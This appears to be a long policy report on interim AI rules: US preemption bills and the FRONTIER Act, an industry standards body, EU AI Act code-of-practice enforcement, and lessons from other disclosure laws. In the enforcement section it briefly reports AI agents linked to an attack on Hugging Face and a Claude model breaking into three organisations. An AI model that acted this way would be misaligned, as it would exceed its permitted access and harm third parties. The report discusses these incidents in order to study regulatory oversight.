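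The new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The federal rules would therefore become a minimum standard for states instead of a maximum. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build their successors.

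Courts would still have to decide what "less strict" means. California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents is looser than 72 hours, but its ban on misleading statements is broader than the July bill's. If a judge compared the laws as a whole, California might lose both provisions or keep both. A clause-by-clause comparison would make more sense, and the final text should require it.

From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House against 173 for the Republicans, and 56 of 100 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill setting a federal floor in the House, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. President Trump, whose administration has pushed for preemption, could then veto it. To override a veto, Democrats would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Any bill that the outgoing Congress hasn't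 passed expires in early January, and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

Democrats don't all agree either. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that when the draft appeared, the leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission said it could not be "the basis for productive dialogue". The rewrite removes what they would have disliked most, but incoming committee leaders are already competing over who will handle AI.

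No federal law yet caps how strict state rules can be, so states can pass something stronger than SB 53. The elections made a strict federal cap less likely for at least two years. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November, and Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress.

### How Washington restricted models without a standard

Federal officials have acted on frontier models without waiting for Congress. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary reviews, led by the National Security Agency, of new frontier models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Bullock writes that in practice this forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public altogether. Officials also delayed OpenAI's GPT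 5.6 before approving it.

The restriction on Fable may have been justified. Bullock says this depends on how serious the vulnerability behind it was, which people disagreed about. But Commerce had no agreed standard to apply and gave Anthropic no due process. Another developer could not have worked out from the case what its own model must or must not do to stay on the market.

In June, the actual alternative to a disclosure law was a sudden decision by officials under a law written for other purposes. Both sides of the debate over interim rules tend instead to compare disclosure laws with the standards that might come later. Disclosure alone would not necessarily have prevented the June decision. Anthropic's April announcement of the unprecedented cyber abilities of its related Mythos model gave officials the information in outline, but they had no procedure for acting on it and still seem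 to have been caught by surprise two months later.

The emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act, introduced six weeks after the Fable order, would supply one. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A longer suspension would require a written finding of fact and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding each time. A company that wilfully defied an order could face criminal charges.

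Other federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure. An administration could try to avoid the procedure by giving a different reason, such as espionage. The Secretary must also apply any methods the Secretary has published for assessing the risk. Until some are published, an order would be better documented than the one against Fable but would not necessarily have a better scientific basis.

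### Who would write the missing standards

In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed that the industry pay for a body to do this work. He modelled it on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that the body would test models for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for deception. Most of its board members would be independent experts. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, the law would require models to pass them before being sold in the United States.

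The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI responded warmly. Dario Amodei of Anthropic still preferred a federal regulator like the one for aviation, but Anthropic joined the work. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was creating a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The planned name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and the companies had first wanted federal oversight, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

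The same month, the White House reached a voluntary accord with six developers. An accord can take effect without a vote in Congress, and it doesn't override state laws. But signatories have no legal duty to keep their promises, and the accord doesn't cover developers that didn't sign. Companies kept the White House commitments of 2023 unevenly, and compliance with this accord will probably be uneven too.

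An industry body could do more than an accord because it would have staff to write and run tests. It could also be quick, since three companies can agree on a chemistry test in months without going through ISO's eight months of fixed ballots. The companies have unreleased models to try the tests on, and they employ many of the people who know how to draw out a model's hidden abilities. Government pay and budgets make it hard for a public agency to compete for those people.

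Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standard-setting and auditing rather than a regulator that the White House controls. The FRONTIER Act is open to this objection because the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary who writes the rules and licenses the auditors.

But a standards body that is independent of the White House could still depend on the companies. If the three founders' best models all score between 60% and 67% on a chemistry test, they have an obvious reason to set the limit at 70%. A board with a majority of outside experts would help, provided the companies don't choose the experts and can't cut the budget after an unwelcome decision.

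Enforcement is the bigger weakness. FINRA has power because federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join, and because the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it and approves its rules. A broker expelled from FINRA generally can't carry on that business, whereas a developer that left the Standards Authority could go on selling its models. Hassabis's plan deals with this by making the tests compulsory later, but Congress would have to pass a law to do that, and it has yet to pass one on frontier AI. He also hasn't explained how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit their models.

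The federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, requires developers to describe how their frameworks incorporate "widely-accepted" national, international and industry practices, and requires auditors to follow generally accepted methods. If the industry's Standards Authority publishes its tests first, they could become the accepted ones because there are no others. The bill would probably stop the authority from acting as a licensed auditor, since applicants must show that they are independent of the AI industry, but other auditors could still use its tests.

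That would get a standard into use sooner than any other available route. It would also let three developers set the level that their competitors, their auditors and perhaps the courts treat as normal. Congress could reduce that risk by copying the rest of the FINRA model and requiring a public agency to approve each of the authority's standards before it counts under the law.

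## The European Union's code of practice as a stand-in for standards

Unlike the United States, the European Union has a law setting out how an industry's safety tests could become a legal standard for frontier models. That law, the 2024 AI Act, lets developers of the most capable models follow a code of practice until a formal standard can replace it. The Act's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, had no such code, and the EU postponed them when their standards came late.

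### How the Act plans for missing standards

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models. The Act leaves open how well they must do this. Under Article 55, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 55.2*, a developer may rely on a code of practice to show compliance "until a harmonised standard is published".

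A harmonised standard is a European standard that a recognised standards body writes to support a particular law, at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Once the Commission lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that meets it gets a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities must treat the company as complying with the parts of the law the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. If a standard required a chemistry filter on any model scoring above 60% on a given test, a developer with that filter would not have to prove that its safeguard was adequate, because the burden of proof would be on the regulator.

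A code of practice carries less weight than a standard. The law firm UGGC Avocats wrote in *AI Act* that signatories should benefit from a presumption of compliance, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act, says such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A signatory gets a recognised way to make its case to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, but the Office can reject that case. A developer that neither follows the code nor meets a standard must show that it complies by "alternative adequate means".

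The amendment also removed one way to give the code more force, the Commission's power to formally approve a code and give it general validity across the EU. Under *Article 56*, the Commission can still write binding common rules if the AI Office finds the code inadequate, but the Commission has already confirmed that the current code is adequate. The Act names the code's successor but sets no date for it.

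### What a signatory promises

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting and published the code on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that covers severe risks. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, available in full from the Future of Life Institute, contains ten commitments.

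A signatory must write a safety framework that covers at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it must define measurable tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached, and estimate when a future model will pass the highest tier reached so far. It must also say which safeguards each tier would require.

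The code goes beyond disclosure at the next step. The developer must decide whether each risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that fail. It may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it finds every risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and where necessary restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework but doesn't require the framework to contain a rule like this.

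Under the code, the hypothetical developer that promised only "appropriate" safeguards would have to set a measurable tier for chemical weapons and explain to the AI Office why its unfiltered model was acceptable. It could still set the tier at 70%, just above the model's score of 67%. The code doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, but it lets a regulator question the level the company chooses.

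OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company also uses for Europe, has no tiers for harmful manipulation. SB 53 allows this, but the European code is more specific. It requires measurable tiers for this risk and allows other criteria only for risks outside the main four. The framework therefore seems to fall short of the code, unless OpenAI has given the AI Office tiers that it hasn't published.

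Signatories must also have independent outsiders evaluate the model before release, unless the model is no riskier than one they can already use as a safe reference, or they searched early and found nobody qualified. The evaluators must get adequate access and time, and the code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks. After release, signatories must give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories normally can't delay these evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, whereas a signatory that dropped its evaluators would usually have to find others.

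### What the AI Office sees and what the public sees

Before release, the developer sends the AI Office a model report. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also explain how the developer ran and scored each relevant evaluation, and give the results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. With that information, a regulator could tell whether two companies' chemistry scores were comparable. The report must describe how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months, and developers must normally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

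The public gets much less:

| Information | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Unredacted, within five business days of the company's approval | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Model report | By release, with redactions only where national security law requires them | A summary of results and safeguards, on the same condition |
| Serious incidents | First, follow-up and final reports | Nothing required |
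| Model architecture and full evaluation details | On request | Nothing required |

Europeans may therefore learn more about companies' frameworks from California's law than from their own code, because SB 53 requires a company to publish the framework itself. But confidentiality lets a developer show the AI Office evidence that would help a competitor or an attacker if it were public, such as the material Anthropic removed from METR's study of how fast its research was accelerating.

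The drawback is that people who write standards can't use evidence they haven't seen. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, argues that the code's evaluations, reports and incident data could become shared infrastructure if developers produced them in forms that regulators elsewhere could interpret. That would require common formats, and somebody would have to decide which results the AI Office can share.

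### Who signed, and who thinks the code is wrong

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the AI Act's duties on transparency and copyright. No leading Chinese developer is on the list. On 18 July 2025, eight days after the code was published, Meta refused to sign it. The Act still binds Meta, and UGGC Avocats reports that the Commission has promised stricter checks for companies that do not sign.

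Meta's stated objection was that the code goes far beyond the Act, and on some points it does. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate their models but, unlike the code, doesn't mention independent outside evaluators. The code also sets a reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't include. But the objection is weaker against a voluntary code than it would be against a regulation, because Meta may propose its own way of complying. Meta can still fairly say that the AI Office will probably judge its alternative against the code.

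Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, argued in April 2025 that model developers had better access to the drafters than civil society did. Some of the drafting did move in the developers' direction, though better access doesn't prove that they got what they wanted. The drafters dropped key performance indicators in the third draft, although the Act suggests that codes include them where appropriate. The final text requires every developer to address four risks, and it treats harm to fundamental rights only as something to consider when looking for others. UGGC Avocats regretted that the code was voluntary.

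The code's glossary defines "best practice" as the methods that developers themselves accept as best, which is the kind of entrenchment critics of interim rules fear. But the code usually requires more. Frameworks and evaluations must be at least "state of the art", which the glossary defines as the forefront of research, going beyond best practice. If the AI Office enforces that wording, the requirement will rise as the science improves, even if most companies don't improve their methods. If the office lacks the experts to identify the forefront, companies will in effect decide where it is.

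The drafters worried about this too. In a statement published with the chapter, they asked the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, pay technical staff far more and recruit much faster. They had written the code for about 5 to 15 developers, and warned that the Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> training operations could soon cover hundreds of models. With that many model reports to read, the regulator would review most of them poorly.

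### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the office can also restrict a model's access to the European market, and that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For OpenAI, 3% would be about $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times SB 53's maximum for a single violation.

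The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. A company that sends misleading answers risks a fine, and the AI Office can run its own tests of the model if the answers are insufficient.

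The AI Office sent requests to both OpenAI and Anthropic after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying Euronews, reports that the requests concerned the attack on Hugging Face and a Claude model's break-ins at three other organisations. The main difference from SB 53 is that the AI Office can test a model when a report leaves questions unanswered, while California's emergency office has no comparable power.

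Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The code sets a five-day deadline for first reports of serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI had connected its agents to the attack by 20 July, so it would have owed a first report by about 25 July, even though nobody was hurt. A final report, due within 60 days of resolving the incident, would have to analyse its root cause, much as METR recommends.

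But OpenAI could reply that access to five datasets may not count as a serious incident. The code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions, and the Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. OpenAI could also reply that the model mainly responsible was internal, while the Act regulates models that developers place on the European market. The code asks signatories to manage risks throughout development, but it is voluntary and can't extend the Act.

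Some observers wanted a faster response. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes a trade body for small technology firms saying that Europe had met the Hugging Face attack with "silence". In the same article, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had urged the Commission to use its powers early, expects the first three to six months to set the tone for years. The Commission also has a political reason for caution. President Trump had accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law.

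By early December, no frontier developer appears to have faced a fine or formal finding. The public cannot tell whether the model reports are of good quality, because only the AI Office has them in full.

### Changing the code without rewriting it

The drafters recommended reviewing the code regularly, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. No revised text appears to have been published yet. The AI Office has instead been settling what the existing text means, partly through a taskforce of signatories that it chairs.

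In July 2026 the taskforce discussed "marginal risk" clauses, which let a developer relax its safeguards because competitors' comparable models already pose the same danger. The AI Office said that companies may rely on these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence, according to *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. This interpretation could directly affect several American companies that had made their promises to pause depend on what rivals did. It also tightened the code without renegotiating its text.

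In October the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on the code's eighth commitment, which concerns who inside a company is responsible for risk. According to its summary, the report draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with a detailed checklist for companies. An auditor could use such a checklist, and a standards committee could start from it.

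The code already serves as a template elsewhere. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a model framework for developers, draws mainly on the code and only secondarily on California's SB 53. Copying the code would spread measurable tiers and a rule against proceeding when the risk is unacceptable. SB 53 requires neither, so entrenching the code would do less harm than entrenching SB 53.

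A harmonised standard could turn out weaker than the code it replaces. Companies would still have good reason to switch, because the standard would give them a presumption of conformity, which the code does not. The safeguard is a recital, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, that requires the AI Office to first assess a standard as suitable to cover the relevant duties. No harmonised standard for frontier models appears close to completion.

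Outsiders might also find a standard harder to influence than the code, which companies, civil society and independent experts commented on over several rounds. In November the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission for more openness in how standards bodies develop AI standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

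### The high-risk rules, which waited

The Act's high-risk rules cover AI used in areas such as recruitment, credit, education and policing, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices and lifts. The EU planned for companies to comply by following harmonised standards from CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies for general and electrical standards. The Commission asked for these standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, which the two bodies missed. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026.

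On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk AI in its Digital Omnibus package. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said this was "not about backing down from the rules" and that standards, specifications and guidelines had to come first, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, a delay of 16 months, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, a delay of a year. The rules for general-purpose models kept their dates.

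| | Frontier models | Stand-alone high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Planned long-term benchmark | Harmonised standard | Harmonised standards |
| What companies could use meanwhile | Code of practice, drafted in about nine months | No equivalent code |
| When the duties apply | 2 August 2025 | 2 December 2027, originally 2 August 2026 |

Some products will remain exempt after the delay ends. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says that a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin falls under them only if its design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities are treated separately. A company could therefore launch a recruitment tool in November 2027 and keep selling the same design to private employers without ever meeting the new requirements. Anyone proposing to wait for standards should estimate how many products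 such a clause would exempt.

The Act also let the Commission write "common specifications" as a stopgap when standards were missing, but these were late too. The Commission had proposed to link the start of the duties to its own confirmation that the supporting tools were ready, with the new dates only as a final limit. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, so the rules will apply in December 2027 even if the standards are still unfinished, unless legislators postpone the rules again.

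In October 2026 the Commission proposed reforms to cut the average time to develop a European standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. Counting from May 2023, six years would end in May 2029, after both new dates. Four years would end in May 2027, but Parliament and the member states have yet to approve the reforms. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that Brussels has only gained time, because the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and a delay doesn't change them.

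Comparing the two halves of the Act is useful but imperfect. The code was written for perhaps 15 companies, most of which already had safety frameworks and specialist staff. The high-risk rules apply to a far larger and more varied group of businesses, and also depend on national authorities and certification bodies, many of which were not ready either. A code for all these businesses would have taken longer to write and been harder to enforce.

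Even so, the comparison weakens the critics' argument that a stopgap delays the real standard, because the high-risk standards ran late without a code to reduce the pressure to finish them. The code could explain the lack of progress on a standard for frontier models, since it gives companies and officials something workable to use, but the immature state of the science could explain it equally well.

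## Disclosure laws in other fields: toxic releases, dietary supplements and climate reporting

No AI disclosure law is old enough to show whether such rules lead to binding standards or take their place. The EU's duties for frontier developers have applied only since August 2025, and California's since January 2026. Some disclosure laws in other fields are decades old. A US law on toxic releases from factories helped bring about binding limits within four years. A US law on dietary supplements took effect in 1994, but manufacturing standards followed only in 2007. Climate reporting went from voluntary recommendations to a global standard in six years, and then several governments backed away from it.

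### What factories had to report

In 1986 Congress passed an emergency planning law in response to chemical accidents, including the 1984 gas leak that killed thousands in Bhopal, India. Almost as an afterthought, the law required manufacturers to tell the public each year how much of each listed toxic chemical they had released. The resulting database is called the Toxics Release Inventory. Graham and Miller (2001), in *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States*, write that people expected little of it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and most environmental groups took little interest because publishing information seemed weak compared with pollution limits backed by penalties.

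Regulators of toxic chemicals were also short of standards in 1986. Congress had passed laws on these chemicals in the 1970s, but by 1986 federal officials had final testing rules for only 26 existing chemicals and had restricted just one class as an unreasonable risk, the chlorofluorocarbons used in aerosol cans. Most of the releases that companies now had to publish were legal.

A factory had to report if it had at least ten full-time employees and handled more than a threshold amount of a listed chemical. The threshold was generally 25,000 pounds a year for a chemical it made or processed and 10,000 pounds for one it used in some other way. The factory filled in a standard form for each chemical, an executive signed off on the figures, and the EPA put them in a public database. But companies could estimate their releases instead of measuring them, and could choose among several estimation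 methods.

In 1985 Henry Waxman, a congressman from California, estimated that industry released 80 million pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year. Companies denounced the figure as paranoia, but the first totals from their own reports came to 2.7 billion pounds, about 34 times as much.

Reported releases fell by 46% between 1988 and 1999. They fell by 37% in the first five years and by 10% in the next five. Companies had made the cheap changes first, and many executives mainly wanted to get off the published lists of top polluters before the next ones came out. The decline has continued more slowly. EPA (2024) reported that releases in 2022 were 21% lower than in 2013.

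### How much of the fall was real

Graham and Miller cite a study of the waste that factories reported between 1991 and 1994, which found that half of the reductions came from changes in how companies classified or calculated waste rather than from actual cuts. A factory could stop reporting an activity by reclassifying it from recycling to part of its production process. Such changes could also raise the figures. When the paper industry adopted new estimating methods in 1994, some mills' reported methanol emissions rose tenfold.

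Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared companies' emissions reports with readings from EPA air monitors. The large drops in emissions that companies reported did not always appear in the monitor readings. The researchers also checked the reports against Benford's law, a pattern in which about 30% of the numbers in many natural datasets begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9. The reported figures for lead and nitric acid did not fit the pattern, which suggests that plants were not estimating those emissions accurately.

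The reports may have become more accurate since. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, applied the same kind of test to lead and found an improvement, which they call a puzzle. But *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007), a study of 18 disclosure policies, points out that nobody audits the inventory systematically. The EPA warned users that the quantities are often estimates and that the inventory doesn't cover every chemical or industry, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *EPA's Toxics Release Inventory doesn't offer full picture of pollution*.

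Even the real reductions did not all come from disclosure. Binding rules on air and water pollution applied to many of the same plants. *What we Know About What we Know About Toxic Polluter Behavior* explains that subtracting the regulated chemicals from the totals doesn't isolate the effect of disclosure, because a company that changes its production process to meet a limit on one chemical may also release less of another. Three paper mills accounted for 40% of the fall in releases to surface water between 1988 and 1999. One had closed, one had cut production because demand was weak, and the third had installed pollution controls under a legal settlement with the EPA.

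It seems safe to conclude that releases fell and that disclosure contributed, though by less than 46%. The air monitors made it much easier for outsiders to judge how far to trust the companies' figures. Frontier AI has no equivalent independent check on developers, except when a victim such as Hugging Face notices an attack.

### Pounds, and what they left out

Every factory reported its releases to the inventory in pounds, a unit everyone already understood. Officials could therefore add up the releases from one company's plants, compare two companies, and track both over time, and journalists could print a ranking. In 1998 Environmental Defense, an advocacy group, launched a website where people could enter their postcode and see what each local plant was releasing. The head of the chemical manufacturers' association promptly warned its members that they would have to make further cuts.

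But pounds don't measure how dangerous a chemical is. Suppose one plant releases 1,000 pounds of a mild irritant and another releases 10 pounds of a potent carcinogen. The first plant ranks as the larger polluter. If it halves its releases, the combined total falls by almost half, but the carcinogen is as dangerous as before. A company could also improve its figures by switching to a toxic chemical that didn't have to be reported.

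Who had to report mattered as much as the unit. For its first decade, the inventory left out metal mines, the largest source of toxic releases. The EPA extended it to mines and power stations from 1998. The following year, 108 metal mines reported 4 billion pounds of releases, compared with 2.3 billion from about 20,700 factories.

AI developers don't yet have even an imperfect common unit like the pound in toxic release reports. A law could create one by requiring them all to run the same chemistry test under the same conditions, without deciding what score is safe. Experience with pounds suggests that a crude unit would still be useful, but that companies would soon learn to improve the number without always reducing the risk.

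### From reporting to binding limits

In 1990, four years after the disclosure law, Congress amended the Clean Air Act and told the EPA to write emission standards for toxic air pollution, industry by industry. Graham and Miller write that the large totals in the first toxic release reports added momentum to the debate and helped the amendments pass. This is the best example of an interim disclosure rule doing what its supporters promise, although Congress had other reasons to act. *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard* reports that lawmakers hoped to repeat an earlier success in regulating toxic discharges into water, and finds that little research has tested how well the resulting air standards worked.

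In the amendments, Congress based the initial standards on technology instead of waiting for scientists to agree on a safe level for each chemical. A standard for an industry's existing plants generally had to be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12% of them. The EPA would later check whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

That approach could help with frontier AI, where nobody agrees on what chemistry score is safe but it may be possible to identify which developer's safeguards are best at blocking dangerous requests. A regulator could then require other developers to match them. Critics of disclosure laws worry that "best practice" will come to mean whatever most companies do, and a rule based on the top performers avoids that. The approach works less well in a small industry. For categories with fewer than 30 plants, the 1990 amendments used the average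 of the best five, but in frontier AI the best five developers make up most of the field.

### Dietary supplements after 1994

Under the US Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994, a company can sell vitamins, herbal remedies and other dietary supplements without first getting approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If a product contains a new ingredient, the company generally has to notify the agency 75 days before selling it and explain why it expects the ingredient to be safe. The FDA doesn't have to approve the notice. To remove a product on safety grounds, the agency has to show that the product is unsafe.

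A company may claim on a dietary supplement's label that the product supports the body's normal functions, such as "helps maintain healthy joints", if it has evidence for the claim and tells the FDA within 30 days of first using it. The company must also state on the label that the FDA has not evaluated the claim and that the product is not meant to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent any disease. Shoppers can learn from this disclaimer that the government has not checked the claim, but not whether the claim is true.

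The 1994 act allowed but did not require the FDA to set manufacturing standards to ensure that supplements contained what their labels said and no contaminants. It set no deadline. The FDA asked for comments in 1997, proposed a rule in 2003 and issued the final version in June 2007, nearly 13 years after the act. The smallest companies had until 2010 to comply. The act also barred any manufacturing standard for which no method of analysis was generally available. A frontier AI law with that clause would forbid most of the standards people want until methods for evaluating compliance were generally available.

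The case of ephedra shows the harm the delay could cause. Companies sold this herbal stimulant for weight loss, and the FDA proposed limits on it in 1997 after reports of heart attacks, strokes and deaths. Critics attacked the evidence, and the agency withdrew much of the proposal in 2000. One manufacturer, Metabolife, had received more than 13,000 health complaints from customers but did not pass them on when they came in because no law required it to. The FDA banned ephedra supplements in 2004. Congress then passed a law, effective at the end of 2007, that required companies to report serious harms.

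Parts of the system are still unfinished. Companies don't have to register each product with the FDA, so the agency has no complete list of what is on sale, and a 2022 bill to require registration failed. In 2011 the FDA published draft guidance on how companies should notify it of new ingredients. It revised the draft in 2016 and had finalized only part of it by 2024. Meanwhile, by the agency's estimate, the market grew from about 4,000 products in 1994 to at least 50,000 by 2019, which gave more companies a reason to defend the existing rules.

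### Whether the supplement law was ever interim

Congress never presented the 1994 act as an interim step toward stricter rules, so this is not the textbook case of entrenchment it resembles. In the act's findings, Congress warned against "unreasonable regulatory barriers" to safe products, and the supplement industry got roughly the permanent system it had asked for. Fung and colleagues describe an "extraordinary lobbying effort" by the industry and health-food shops, which won supplements their own rules, ultimately less restrictive than those for other food, even though little was known about the products' benefits and risks.

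The act is therefore weak evidence that a temporary rule becomes permanent by accident, but better evidence of the effects of drafting. Congress left the stronger part of the system to an agency's discretion with no deadline, placed the burden of proof on that agency, and let companies keep reports of harm to themselves for 13 years. An AI law drafted the same way could produce a similar result, whatever its sponsors intended. Illinois's audit duty has a start date, and the FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write minimum requirements. SB 53 requires neither audits nor the development of minimum safety requirements.

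### Climate reporting

Climate reporting was voluntary at first. The Financial Stability Board, a body of central banks, finance ministries and regulators from the world's largest economies, set up the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) in 2015 because investors could not compare companies' exposure to climate change. In 2017 the task force recommended 11 disclosures covering how a company governs climate risk, how the risk affects its strategy, how it manages the risk, and which metrics and targets it uses. As with SB 53, companies were to describe their practices without having to meet a minimum standard for them.

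The task force's last progress report found that 58% of the public companies it reviewed had made at least five of the 11 recommended disclosures for 2022, up from 18% two years earlier, but only 4% had made all 11. By then Britain and New Zealand, among others, had turned the recommendations into legal duties for large companies.

In June 2023 the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), which belongs to the foundation behind the accounting rules used in most of the world, incorporated the recommendations into two formal standards. The task force disbanded that October. The voluntary list had taken six years to become an international standard. The ISSB used the list as its starting point, and supporters of interim AI rules hope that standard-setters will use safety frameworks the same way.

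The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) had two advantages that an AI committee lacks. Companies could already express their emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that converts other greenhouse gases according to how much they warm the planet. The ISSB's standards also cover only reporting and set no limit on emissions, so a company can meet them in full while its emissions rise. An AI standard built the same way would make developers' chemistry scores comparable but would not determine which models were too dangerous to release.

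Governments then moved in both directions:

| Jurisdiction | What happened |
|---|---|
| Australia | Made climate reporting based on the ISSB standard compulsory for the largest companies from January 2025 |
| Japan | Published standards based on the ISSB's in March 2025, with duties for the largest listed companies planned from 2027 |
| United States | The securities regulator adopted a climate rule in March 2024, paused it a month later when opponents sued, and stopped defending it in March 2025 |
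| Canada | Securities regulators paused work on a compulsory rule in April 2025 |
| European Union | Agreed in December 2025 to limit its own, broader reporting law to companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover |
| New Zealand | Announced in October 2025 that it would exempt many smaller listed companies |

By mid-2025 the foundation that oversees the ISSB counted 36 jurisdictions that had adopted or otherwise used its standards, or were finalising plans to do so. The American rule collapsed before any company had to report under it. The European Commission had estimated that a milder version of the cut would exempt about 80% of the companies the EU law covered.

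Entrenchment theory predicts that a weak rule will survive and block a stronger one, but climate reporting suggests that even the weak rule may not last once governments start to worry about costs and competitiveness. For AI, this risk is greatest where a single legislature or agency can undo the rule. The global climate standard gave some protection because Australia and Japan could keep using it after the United States had stopped.

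### Which disclosure laws get better

Fung, Graham and Weil (2002), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, try to explain why some disclosure systems improve while others produce only paperwork. They count a system as improving if it covers more of the problem, its information becomes more accurate, and more people use that information. They consider such improvement necessary for success but not sufficient, since a system can inform people better without changing what companies do.

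They expect most disclosure laws to weaken over time. Legislators usually pass them after a crisis, and public attention soon moves on. The costs fall on a few companies, which have strong reasons to organise against the laws, while the benefits are spread across millions of people who each have little reason to organise in their defence. Companies also keep finding loopholes, so a law becomes less effective unless it is updated.

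A system can escape this if organised groups use the information and press for more of it, or if some of the companies that must disclose come to benefit from doing so. The systems with both kinds of support do best:

| US disclosure law | Organised users | Disclosers who benefit | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage lending, to expose discrimination | Community groups | Some city banks that lend to riskier borrowers | Grew steadily in detail and coverage |
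| Nutrition labels | Public health and consumer groups | Makers of healthier food, and firms avoiding different state rules | Gained support for extension to more products |
| Campaign contributions | Groups across the political spectrum | Very few | Advanced and retreated with each scandal |
| Trade union finances | Almost none | Almost none | Barely changed for about 40 years |

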